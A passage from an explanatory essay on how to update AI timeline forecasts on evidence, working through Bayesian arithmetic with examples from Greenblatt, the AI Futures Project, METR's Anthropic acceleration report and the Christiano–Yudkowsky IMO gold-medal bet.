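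The constraint applies only when both forecasts have the same deadline. The hypothetical forecaster introduced at the start gave the milestone a 10 per cent chance by its earlier deadline and the breakthrough a 20 per cent chance by 2040. These forecasts are coherent even if the breakthrough requires the milestone, because AI could reach the milestone a few years after its deadline and still produce the breakthrough by 2040.

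The size of the update also depends on when the milestone arrives. Suppose the shared deadline is the end of 2030, and the forecaster spreads the 2 per cent evenly over the four years from 2027. They think that if the milestone arrives in 2027, the breakthrough has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the deadline, falling to 30 per cent for a milestone in 2028, 15 per cent for 2029 and 5 per cent for 2030. These average 25 per cent, which is the chance of the breakthrough given only that the milestone arrives by the deadline. If the forecaster sees the milestone arrive in 2027, their forecast should be 50 per cent.

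Real forecasts often contain a chain of such steps. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described one in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). The first step is AI that can complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person a month. The next step is the automation of research engineering, and the last is the automation of all AI research and development (R&D). Greenblatt gave the first step a 25 per cent chance by the start of 2028 and the last a 15 per cent chance by the start of 2029.

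The chance that AI takes the first step on time and reaches full automation a year later cannot exceed 15 per cent. The first step had a 25 per cent chance of happening on time, so if it did, the chance of full automation a year later would be at most 15/25, or 60 per cent. Greenblatt thought it unlikely even then, because the second step would probably take about two years and the third between three months and a year and a half.

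### Symptoms of general progress

Few milestones are strictly necessary for a breakthrough. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, publishes a closely watched measure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. Building transformative AI doesn't require reaching a particular time horizon, but the AI Futures Project considers the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

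A milestone like this affects the breakthrough indirectly, by changing what the forecaster thinks about progress in general. Let F be the hypothesis that progress is fast, and assume that the milestone matters only as evidence about F. The probability of the breakthrough is

P(B) = P(F) × P(B | F) + P(not-F) × P(B | not-F)

so the update has a simple form:

change in P(B) = change in P(F) × [P(B | F) − P(B | not-F)]

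Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 20 per cent chance, and gives the milestone a 30 per cent chance if progress is fast and 5 per cent if it isn't. Reaching the milestone raises the probability of fast progress to 60 per cent. If the breakthrough has a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040 under fast progress and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, its overall probability rises from 20 to 40 per cent. This 20-point rise is half the rise in the probability of fast progress. Further milestones of the same kind could never take the forecast for the breakthrough above 60 per cent, because that is its probability even if fast progress is certain.

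The second factor depends on the breakthrough. For the automation of all human labour by 2040, a forecaster might say 8 per cent if progress is fast and 3 per cent if it isn't, because employers and regulators would also have to change. The same milestone would then raise the forecast by only 2 points.

### Separate routes

Greenblatt found a possible separate route in early 2026, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) explains. On some programming jobs, an AI can write a set of tests and then keep revising its program until it passes them. It may make many bad decisions, but the tests catch most of them. Using this method, AI systems completed projects that would have taken people months or years, including a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Greenblatt had expected the time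 horizon on such jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it appeared to be about 20 times as long.

If that success had depended entirely on easy checking, it would be weak evidence of AI's ability to do research, where experiments are expensive and much depends on choosing the right ones. Greenblatt found AI systems poor at this kind of judgement and thought it was improving much more slowly than their other skills.

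A separate route to the milestone can weaken the evidence even when nobody knows whether AI took it. In the earlier example, the forecaster moved from 20 to 40 per cent on the breakthrough. Adding a route with an independent 20 per cent chance of producing the milestone, whether or not progress is fast, brings the milestone's total chance to 44 per cent if progress is fast and 24 per cent if it isn't. Reaching the milestone then raises the probability of fast progress to only 31 per cent and that of the breakthrough to only 26 per cent. Learning that AI had used the separate route would lower both probabilities again, an effect known as explaining away.

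Greenblatt still made a large update, almost doubling the estimated chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028. This was partly because these jobs are hard by ordinary standards, and Greenblatt had not expected AI to manage them yet. Greenblatt also thought this kind of progress might contribute to the breakthrough, since AI that is very good at checkable programming can build research tools and write faster versions of experiments. Greenblatt estimated that this would help moderately until companies hit another obstacle.

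The main uncertainty may be whether a milestone lies on a separate route. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that outsiders don't know how much AI improves at other tasks when it is trained on tasks with checkable answers. If it improves a lot, success in coding and mathematics reflects general progress. If it improves little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain mediocre at running a small business.

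Wiblin therefore pays particular attention to two businesses that Andon Labs has put under AI management. When Wiblin recorded the episode in July 2026, the café in Stockholm had spent all but $2,000 of its original $18,000 in two months, and the shop in San Francisco had gone from $94,000 to $64,000. A profit at either would be a very big update for Wiblin, because companies have not focused on training AI for that sort of work.

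### A milestone that arrives nine years early

Many forecasters think in dates, and for them the natural question is how many years to take off. If the milestone is a necessary step, the date of the breakthrough is the date of the milestone plus a gap:

T(breakthrough) = T(milestone) + gap

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster expected AI to reach the milestone in 2035 and the breakthrough ten years later, in 2045. These are averages over all the dates they thought possible. AI then reaches the milestone in 2026. The new expected date for the breakthrough is 2026 plus the gap the forecaster now expects between the two.

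| What the early milestone implies about the gap | New gap | New date for the breakthrough | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 2036 | 9 years earlier |
| Progress is faster, so the gap is shorter | 4 years | 2030 | 15 years earlier |
| The milestone was a smaller step than it seemed, so the gap is longer | 15 years | 2041 | 4 years earlier |

In the top row, the gap doesn't depend on when the milestone arrives. This might be right if the remaining work is of a different sort, such as building factories, and won't go any faster just because the first part went well.

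The middle row assumes that whatever sped up progress toward the milestone will continue. The forecaster expected to wait 15 years for the milestone and waited six, so progress was 2.5 times as fast as expected. At that speed, a ten-year gap between the milestone and the breakthrough shrinks to four years.

In the bottom row, the forecaster had thought the milestone was most of the way to the breakthrough, but now decides that more of the difficulty lies beyond it. If the gap between the two grew by a full nine years, to 19, the breakthrough would stay in 2045.

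There are many possibilities between these rows. If the milestone date and the gap follow a joint normal distribution (the familiar bell curve, extended to two quantities), then for each year the milestone comes early, the expected date of the breakthrough moves forward by

1 + r × (spread of the gap / spread of the milestone date)

years. The spreads are standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the milestone date and the gap. Take a spread of six years for the milestone and five for the gap. With no correlation, nine years early means nine years off the breakthrough. With a correlation of 0.6, so that early milestones tend to have short gaps after them, it means 13.5 years. With a correlation of −0.6 it means 4.5.

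Forecasters usually publish medians instead of averages, and medians don't add up the way averages do. Suppose a milestone is one, two or ten years away, with equal chances, and the gap between it and the breakthrough is also one, two or ten years, independently. The median wait for the milestone and the median gap are both two years, but the median wait for the breakthrough is 11 years, because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the total long. If AI reached the milestone today, two years ahead of its median, the median wait for the breakthrough would fall by nine years, from 11 to two, even though the gap is independent of when the milestone arrives. The average wait for the breakthrough would fall by 4.3 years, which is the average wait for the milestone.

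Greenblatt warns against estimating the time between two milestones by subtracting their median dates. The milestones are TED-AI and "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median dates for them are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the time from parity to TED-AI is only about 1.75 years.

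All three rows of the table have parallels in Greenblatt's own forecasts. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered the claim that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, made the company's staff as productive as if they worked four times as fast. If that were true, Greenblatt would have moved the median for the Automated Coder from four years away to 1.3, and the median for AI R&D parity from five years away to 2.5. These shifts of 2.7 and 2.5 years are close to the independent case. Greenblatt explained that nearly all of this update would come from learning that AI was further along, and little from expecting faster progress.

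Elsewhere, Greenblatt expects a shorter gap between parity and TED-AI if parity comes early. In the August 2025 post, Greenblatt wrote that if research engineering proved surprisingly easy to automate, the gap between automating it and automating the rest of AI research would probably be larger. These positions are compatible because a milestone can come early for different reasons. A forecaster has to know or guess the reason before choosing a row.

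### News that has already had its effect

Most of the rise in a breakthrough forecast may come from earlier news, before AI reaches the milestone. Take the forecaster who gave a necessary milestone 2 per cent and the breakthrough 0.5 per cent, which implies a 25 per cent chance of the breakthrough if the milestone is reached. Suppose AI then narrowly fails in a trial, and the forecaster raises the milestone to 60 per cent. If the near miss affects the breakthrough forecast only by making the milestone more likely, that forecast rises to 60 per cent of 25 per cent, or 15 per cent. When AI later succeeds, it rises from 15 to 25 per cent. Had the forecaster already reached 95 per cent for the milestone, success would add only 1.25 percentage points.

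Someone who ignored the near miss would jump from 0.5 to 25 per cent on the day of the success, and so reach the right estimate late. Counting the news twice is a worse mistake. On the original figures, success had a likelihood ratio of about 66 in favour of the breakthrough. A forecaster who had already moved to 15 per cent after the near miss, and then applied the full ratio, would arrive at 92 per cent instead of 25.

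Greenblatt guards against a version of this mistake. Greenblatt's forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI came closer to automating AI research, so shortening the timelines when that speed-up begins would count that part of the effect twice.

An impressive result therefore need not change a well-informed forecaster's timelines. Wiblin reviewed the evidence from the first half of 2026 and found that METR's time horizon had kept doubling about every four months. Wiblin called this impressive but had expected it, so it required no update. The same was largely true when an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in discrete geometry in May, because Wiblin already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. However, useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than Wiblin expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than expected. Overall,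 Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year.

### Milestones that fail to arrive

Time that passes without a milestone is also evidence. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so the median is the start of 2032. If three years pass without the milestone, the remaining probability is spread over seven years and the median moves to the middle of 2033, six months later for each year of waiting. If the gap between the milestone and the breakthrough is independent of the milestone's date, the breakthrough's average date becomes later by the same amount.

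Another forecaster might give the milestone a constant 10 per cent chance each year. Their median date then moves one year later for every year that AI does not reach it. They learn nothing from the delay about how hard the milestone is, but their probability that AI will reach it by any fixed date still falls.

Greenblatt's revision in an August 2025 Redwood Research post is a published example. At the start of that year, Greenblatt thought it plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning and make unusually fast progress, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tests by August. Instead, according to the post, the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without the large jumps Greenblatt had considered possible.

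Greenblatt lowered the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 per cent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 per cent. Half of the 10 points removed from the years before 2029 moved to the next four years, and half to 2033 or later. Greenblatt also saw a reason to raise the 2033 figure, because steady progress made it safer to extrapolate the trend, but thought the absence of jumps mattered more.

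This kind of evidence is easiest to use when a forecaster has predicted what should happen along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better to also predict what would happen before powerful AI arrives. Without such predictions, people who disagree with a forecast may have nothing definite to check until its deadline.

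### Revisions to published timelines

The table lists several revisions from 2025 and 2026. The Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| When | Whose forecast | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | AI R&D fully automated by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
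| Early 2026 | Greenblatt | The same | 15% | About 26% |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder (median) | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |

Greenblatt's forecast for 2029 ended up almost exactly where it had started 15 months earlier, but both updates could still have been reasonable. In August 2025, the expected jumps had not come. By early 2026, several new models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and AI had completed the large programming projects. A coherent forecaster will sometimes reverse direction, as long as they could not have predicted the reversal.

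The AI Futures Project also lengthened its timelines before shortening them. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters had revised their view of how one stage leads to the next, rather than responding to a single event.

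In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was going at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. If it continued at that pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. This is the middle row of the earlier table in reverse, since slow progress before the milestone also stretches the gap after it, from one year to about a year and a half. (Later data raised the pace to about 75 per cent. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates back.)

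The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for its April 2026 revisions. First, METR's time horizon was growing faster than the group had thought, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Second, Kokotajlo decided that the Automated Coder needed less ability than previously assumed, and after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the required time horizon at 80 per cent reliability from three years to one.

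Both forecasters moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, roughly as much as their medians for the Automated Coder. This would happen if the gap between the two milestones were independent of when the first arrived. Lowering the bar for the Automated Coder could have lengthened the gap, because AI would have more left to learn afterwards. Faster general progress could have shortened it, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

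The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

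They conditionalized on the observed speed-up by keeping only the model's simulation runs that matched it. Each run uses different assumptions about quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how quickly AI's research judgement is improving. In the runs they kept, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date became later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November.

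The research speed-up changes forecasts for later steps so much because it shows that AI is already good at research and also brings those steps closer by making research faster. All the group's forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

Filtering can only select among runs of a model that has just made a bad prediction. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. It also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. All of these dates are near, but some of the extrapolations rely on Anthropic's own reports, so they are not fully independent checks.

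The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A forecaster who only partly trusts METR's judgement should update less than one who trusts it fully.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, suspects that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so a METR report that broadly agreed with them should not have been a shock. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent.

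This criticism is fair to anyone who had ignored the companies' statements, but less so to people who had examined them and found them doubtful. In April, Greenblatt thought Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in productivity was very unlikely to be right in the sense that mattered, and guessed that AI was as useful as having staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Greenblatt converts such a figure, L, into the speed of overall AI progress with a rough formula:

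speed = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is there because faster researchers still have to share the same computers. The final third is progress from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. An L of 1.55 gives a speed of about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May. Their November figure of 1.7 requires an L of about 3.7, close to the fourfold gain that would have made Greenblatt radically shorten the timelines. An independent estimate this high would have been important new evidence for someone with Greenblatt's views in April.

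The METR report may shift forecasts less for events beyond the automation of research. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organisation Forethought makes a strong update on how soon AI will automate AI R&D. He makes a moderate update on whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is superintelligent.

An intelligence explosion needs a loop of three links, and Davidson considers how much the report reveals about each:

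- **Better AI does more research work.** The report is strong evidence for this link, because the amount of useful work grew much faster than AI's test scores would have suggested.
- **More research work produces more research effort overall.** The evidence here is slight. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed although growth in training compute did not accelerate, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But a shortage of computers for experiments could still stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.
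- **More research effort produces better AI.** Davidson finds this link a little stronger than before, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find.

The loop needs all three links to hold, so strong evidence about the first isn't enough to show that it will work. Davidson is still unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Even without one, he expects progress to become much faster if AI automates AI research, so someone forecasting transformative AI might reasonably update more than someone forecasting superintelligence.

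## The Olympiad gold medal, an update stated in advance

Few forecasters say in advance how far a milestone would change their minds. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote down how far he would update if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than three years before AI reached that standard. Readers can check his figures against Bayes' rule and compare the gold he had in mind with the one AI systems earned.

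### Two forecasts of a gold medal

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, each worth seven points. Four complete solutions are enough for gold in some years, while others require five.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in November 2021 and looked for an event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the one they found, which was whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the second figure as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of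 these Olympiads. (The superforecasters' figure for a gold was lower still, at 2.3 per cent.)

Christiano's estimate had risen a long way within a week, without any news about AI. His snap judgement was that a gold by 2025 was out of the question, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs. In a later comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on the same question, he called this a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks are in a field one knows. He thought that this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final estimate too low.

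He thought gold was twice as likely as solving the hardest problem because a machine might get lucky with the exam. He thought the most likely route was a fairly traditional theorem-proving program that could handle geometry, inequalities and certain kinds of equation. That would be enough for gold in perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of years, when the cutoff was low and the right problems came up. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time.

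### The updates Christiano announced

In the same post, Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in the power of AI, from 30 to 50 per cent. He presented these figures as rough guesses. Everything else in the table can be calculated from them and the 8 per cent.

| Claim | Before | After a gold | After no gold | Chance of a gold if the claim is true | Chance of a gold if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
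|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.3 |

A gold occurs in 8 per cent of all futures, and transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 40 per cent of those, or 3.2 per cent of all futures. Since transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 25 per cent of futures overall, a gold occurs in 3.2/25, or 12.8 per cent, of them. Another 4.8 per cent of all futures have a gold but no transformative AI by 2040. Futures without transformative AI by then make up 75 per cent of the total, so a gold occurs in 4.8/75, or 6.4 per cent, of them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 12.8/6.4, or 2, and a gold raises the odds of transformative AI by 2040 from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40 per cent.

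Christiano's forecasts implied a 92 per cent chance of no gold, and a 21.8 per cent chance of no gold but transformative AI by 2040. If no gold had come, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should therefore have been 21.8/92, or 23.7 per cent. Four years of failure at the Olympiad should have lowered his estimate by only 1.3 percentage points, whereas a gold should have raised it by 15.

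Christiano planned a moderate update, to 1.6 times his earlier probability of transformative AI by 2040. An 8 per cent event can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by up to 12.5, which would have been enough to make him certain. One reason for the smaller update was that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate, so a sudden advance would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and he didn't think the result would settle much about the nature of intelligence.

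Christiano thought people understood the near future of AI well enough to be justifiably surprised if a machine won gold. He would treat a gold as evidence that his error bars were too narrow, which would favour Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. This update would widen the range of his other forecasts, whether or not it moved their medians.

### One bit of epistemic credit

The two men staked no money. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits of "epistemic credit", which amount to the difference between the two men's logarithmic scores:

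- If AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8), or 1 bit.
- If it does not, Christiano gains log₂(92/84), or 0.13 bits, about an eighth of a bit.

Yudkowsky's possible gain was larger because it was less likely. Under his own forecast, each man expected to gain on average. Christiano saw a 92 per cent chance of gaining 0.13 bits and an 8 per cent chance of losing one bit, for an expected gain of 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky saw a 16 per cent chance of gaining one bit and an 84 per cent chance of losing 0.13, for an expected gain of 0.05.

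Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for calling such an unlikely event. But if Christiano had said one third and Yudkowsky two thirds, a gold would also have earned Yudkowsky one bit, because only the ratio of their probabilities for the actual outcome counts. A miss would then have earned Christiano a full bit instead of an eighth of one. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky should name a higher figure in advance if he believed it. If Yudkowsky had said 30 per cent, the estimate one commenter on the post offered, a gold would have earned him 1.9 bits and a miss would have earned Christiano 0.4.

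An observer who at first gives Yudkowsky and Christiano equal weight would put the chance of a gold at 12 per cent. After a gold, Bayes' rule gives Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and after a miss it gives Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. Christiano noted that a prediction market would produce the same result if both bet by the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that maximises the long-run growth of one's money. If each started with 1,000 units and bet at the average price of 12 per cent, a gold would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667. A miss would move only about 45 units from Yudkowsky to Christiano.

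Christiano originally wrote that observers should shift their weights in this way. A commenter on the same post objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was "far too strong", because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have multiplied the winner's weight by about 1.05 after a gold and 1.005 after a miss, and would have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025.

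Christiano largely accepted this. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the observer wants to know whose general model of AI is right. He moved the passage about weights to a footnote and agreed that the passage was unreasonable as a prescription.

A small calculation shows how much doubt the commenter's figures require. Suppose there is only a 7 per cent chance that the forecasts of 8 and 16 per cent faithfully express the two men's models of AI, and that otherwise both models would really have implied 12 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a gold is then

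(0.07 × 16 + 0.93 × 12) / (0.07 × 8 + 0.93 × 12) = 12.28 / 11.72 ≈ 1.05

For a miss, the ratio is about 1.006. An observer who gave a 50% chance that the forecasts reflected the models would get a ratio of 1.4 for a gold. That seems fairer for two people who had argued about AI at length, but the commenter was right that the ratio can't exceed 2.

Yudkowsky also gained credit only relative to Christiano. Another commenter guessed that most people who worked in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold above 16 per cent, and Christiano admitted he was somewhat uneasy that his side of the bet was the more contrarian one. If the commenter's guess was right, a large part of the field gained credit relative to Yudkowsky.

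### The gold of July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's for the company.

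The Manifold market would settle as "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders on Manifold had argued over whether a model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems late, and Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He later set out detailed conditions:

- The system had to exist before the contest, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
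- It had to submit a single proof for each problem, and only complete solutions would count.
- A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

The last condition mattered for OpenAI, which had taken part without the organisers' supervision. When the company announced its result, one commenter thought it did not yet meet the bet's standard but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. A later comment on Christiano's post reports that the market settled as "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

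Neither man appears to have published revised probabilities after the gold medal, so nobody can check whether Christiano moved his probability of transformative AI to 40 per cent, or whether the medal changed Yudkowsky's expectations at all.

Christiano's 2022 post covers roughly this case. He wrote that if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That puts his forecast for transformative AI between 25 and 40 per cent. We can get a more definite figure by assuming that the 40 per cent was an average over all golds, and that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold. His forecasts of 8 per cent for a gold and 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem then make golds with and without that problem equally likely. If solving it would have taken him to 45 per cent, a gold without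 it should take him to 35 per cent.

Some of the update should also have come before the contest began. A few days earlier, Manifold's traders put the chance of a gold at 45 per cent. Under Christiano's conditional forecasts, that implies about a 31 per cent chance of transformative AI. Christiano had said he would make none of these updates if an AI won only silver, but a Google system's silver-level score in 2024 made a gold in 2025 much more plausible, so it should have moved the forecast too.

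Christiano wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. A well-calibrated forecaster will see progress that fast about one time in ten, which is close to the chance he had given a gold medal. By that account, his forecast was reasonable and he was unlucky. The argument for a larger update would be that forecasters were also surprised in the same direction on many other questions.

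### Epoch AI's case that the gold taught little

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medal revealed almost nothing new about what AI could do. Its argument is mostly about the exam.

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". The contest usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 Chen rated the five problems that the models solved at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50.

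AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five they solved in July. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, solved an Olympiad problem that Chen rated 40. In May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 when testers gave it several attempts.

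The likelihood ratio here is close to 1. Suppose one person thinks the best language models can solve problems rated up to 30, and another thinks they can solve problems rated up to 45. Both would have predicted five solutions and one failure, so the result favors neither view. If the sixth problem had been rated 40, their predictions would have differed. As Epoch AI puts it, the exam placed AI's ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", where informed observers already thought it was.

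Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that four of the five solved problems could be done with routine work or the obvious approach. The models solved the hardest of these, problem 3, the same way people did. The fifth was problem 1, the easiest for people, which asks about covering a triangular array of points with lines. The key step is to see that, in any large case, one line must run along a side of the triangle, so removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. A person can see this from a drawing, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. On problem 6, which requires creativity and a long proof, no language model even found the right answer.

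The article does credit the models with greater reliability. Each had a single chance to submit, and neither left a gap in any of its five proofs, which is some evidence for that claim. If errors are independent, a system that gets each such proof right 80 per cent of the time would complete all five 33 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would do so 77 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the more reliable system is about 2.4. Software can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so the result is also a hint that models can learn to meet standards that experts recognise but cannot easily program.

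Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would cause excitement from results that would be informative. It gave AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of gold, almost entirely because the exam might be one that the system could grind through. Seeing an event that had a 70 per cent chance can multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1.43. Christiano had made his forecast when a gold seemed remote, so the result could call for a much larger update from him than from Epoch AI in July 2025, even if the two agreed completely in August about what AI could do.

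Epoch AI should have been more surprised that two language models solved problem 3. The same article had given only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. That result alone could have justified a large update, but most of the apparent jump in ability is explained by problem 3 turning out to be unusually easy, so that even the public Gemini model could sometimes solve it.

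Epoch AI's conclusion applies to people who had followed AI mathematics closely. The article says that someone who didn't know AI could solve easy and medium Olympiad problems should certainly update. That would include a forecaster who gave a low probability in 2022 and had paid no attention since.

### Why the kind of system mattered

Others thought the important news was how the models had done it. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, wrote that it came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and giving the model longer on each problem, not from methods specific to the Olympiad. His colleague Noam Brown contrasted the model with earlier systems that had mastered Go or poker and could do little else. He added that the result had surprised many researchers inside OpenAI.

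Epoch AI tested a hypothesis about the level of AI's ability, namely whether it can solve problems rated 40. Whether a general language model can learn to write long proofs without special machinery is a different hypothesis, about where the ability comes from. It matters more for forecasts of transformative AI because a general method is more likely to work in other fields. The same five solutions can have a likelihood ratio near 1 for the hypothesis about level and well above 1 for the one about source.

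Christiano had expected that a gold, if it came, would probably come from a theorem-proving program. Suppose that 6 of the 8 percentage points he gave to a gold were for specialised provers and 2 were for general language models, and that he would have put transformative AI by 2040 at 35 per cent after a gold from a specialised prover. For the weighted average to match his published 40 per cent, his forecast after a gold from a general model would have to be 55 per cent. The failure on problem 6 is a reason for a lower forecast, and we can't tell from the published figure how he would have weighed it against the model's generality.

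There were reasons to be cautious about the claim of generality. OpenAI published its proofs but few details of its training. Google had given its model good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the Olympiad. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that results can depend heavily on how much time and help a contestant gets, and declined to comment on self-reported scores whose methods had not been disclosed in advance. Some sceptics doubted that skill at proofs would carry over to work that is harder to check.

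Epoch AI mentions that a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported getting the full gold performance from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by organising its work into several steps, without further training. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that the ability was not new. The result also points towards generality, because it suggests that an ordinary commercial model had acquired the ability, as those impressed by the gold had been saying.

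A forecaster in August 2025 had good reason to update on how general the method was, but only partially until the companies released their models or explained the training. Epoch AI's advice to wait for a better test was sound for judging how difficult a problem AI could solve.

### Daniel Litt's wager on research papers

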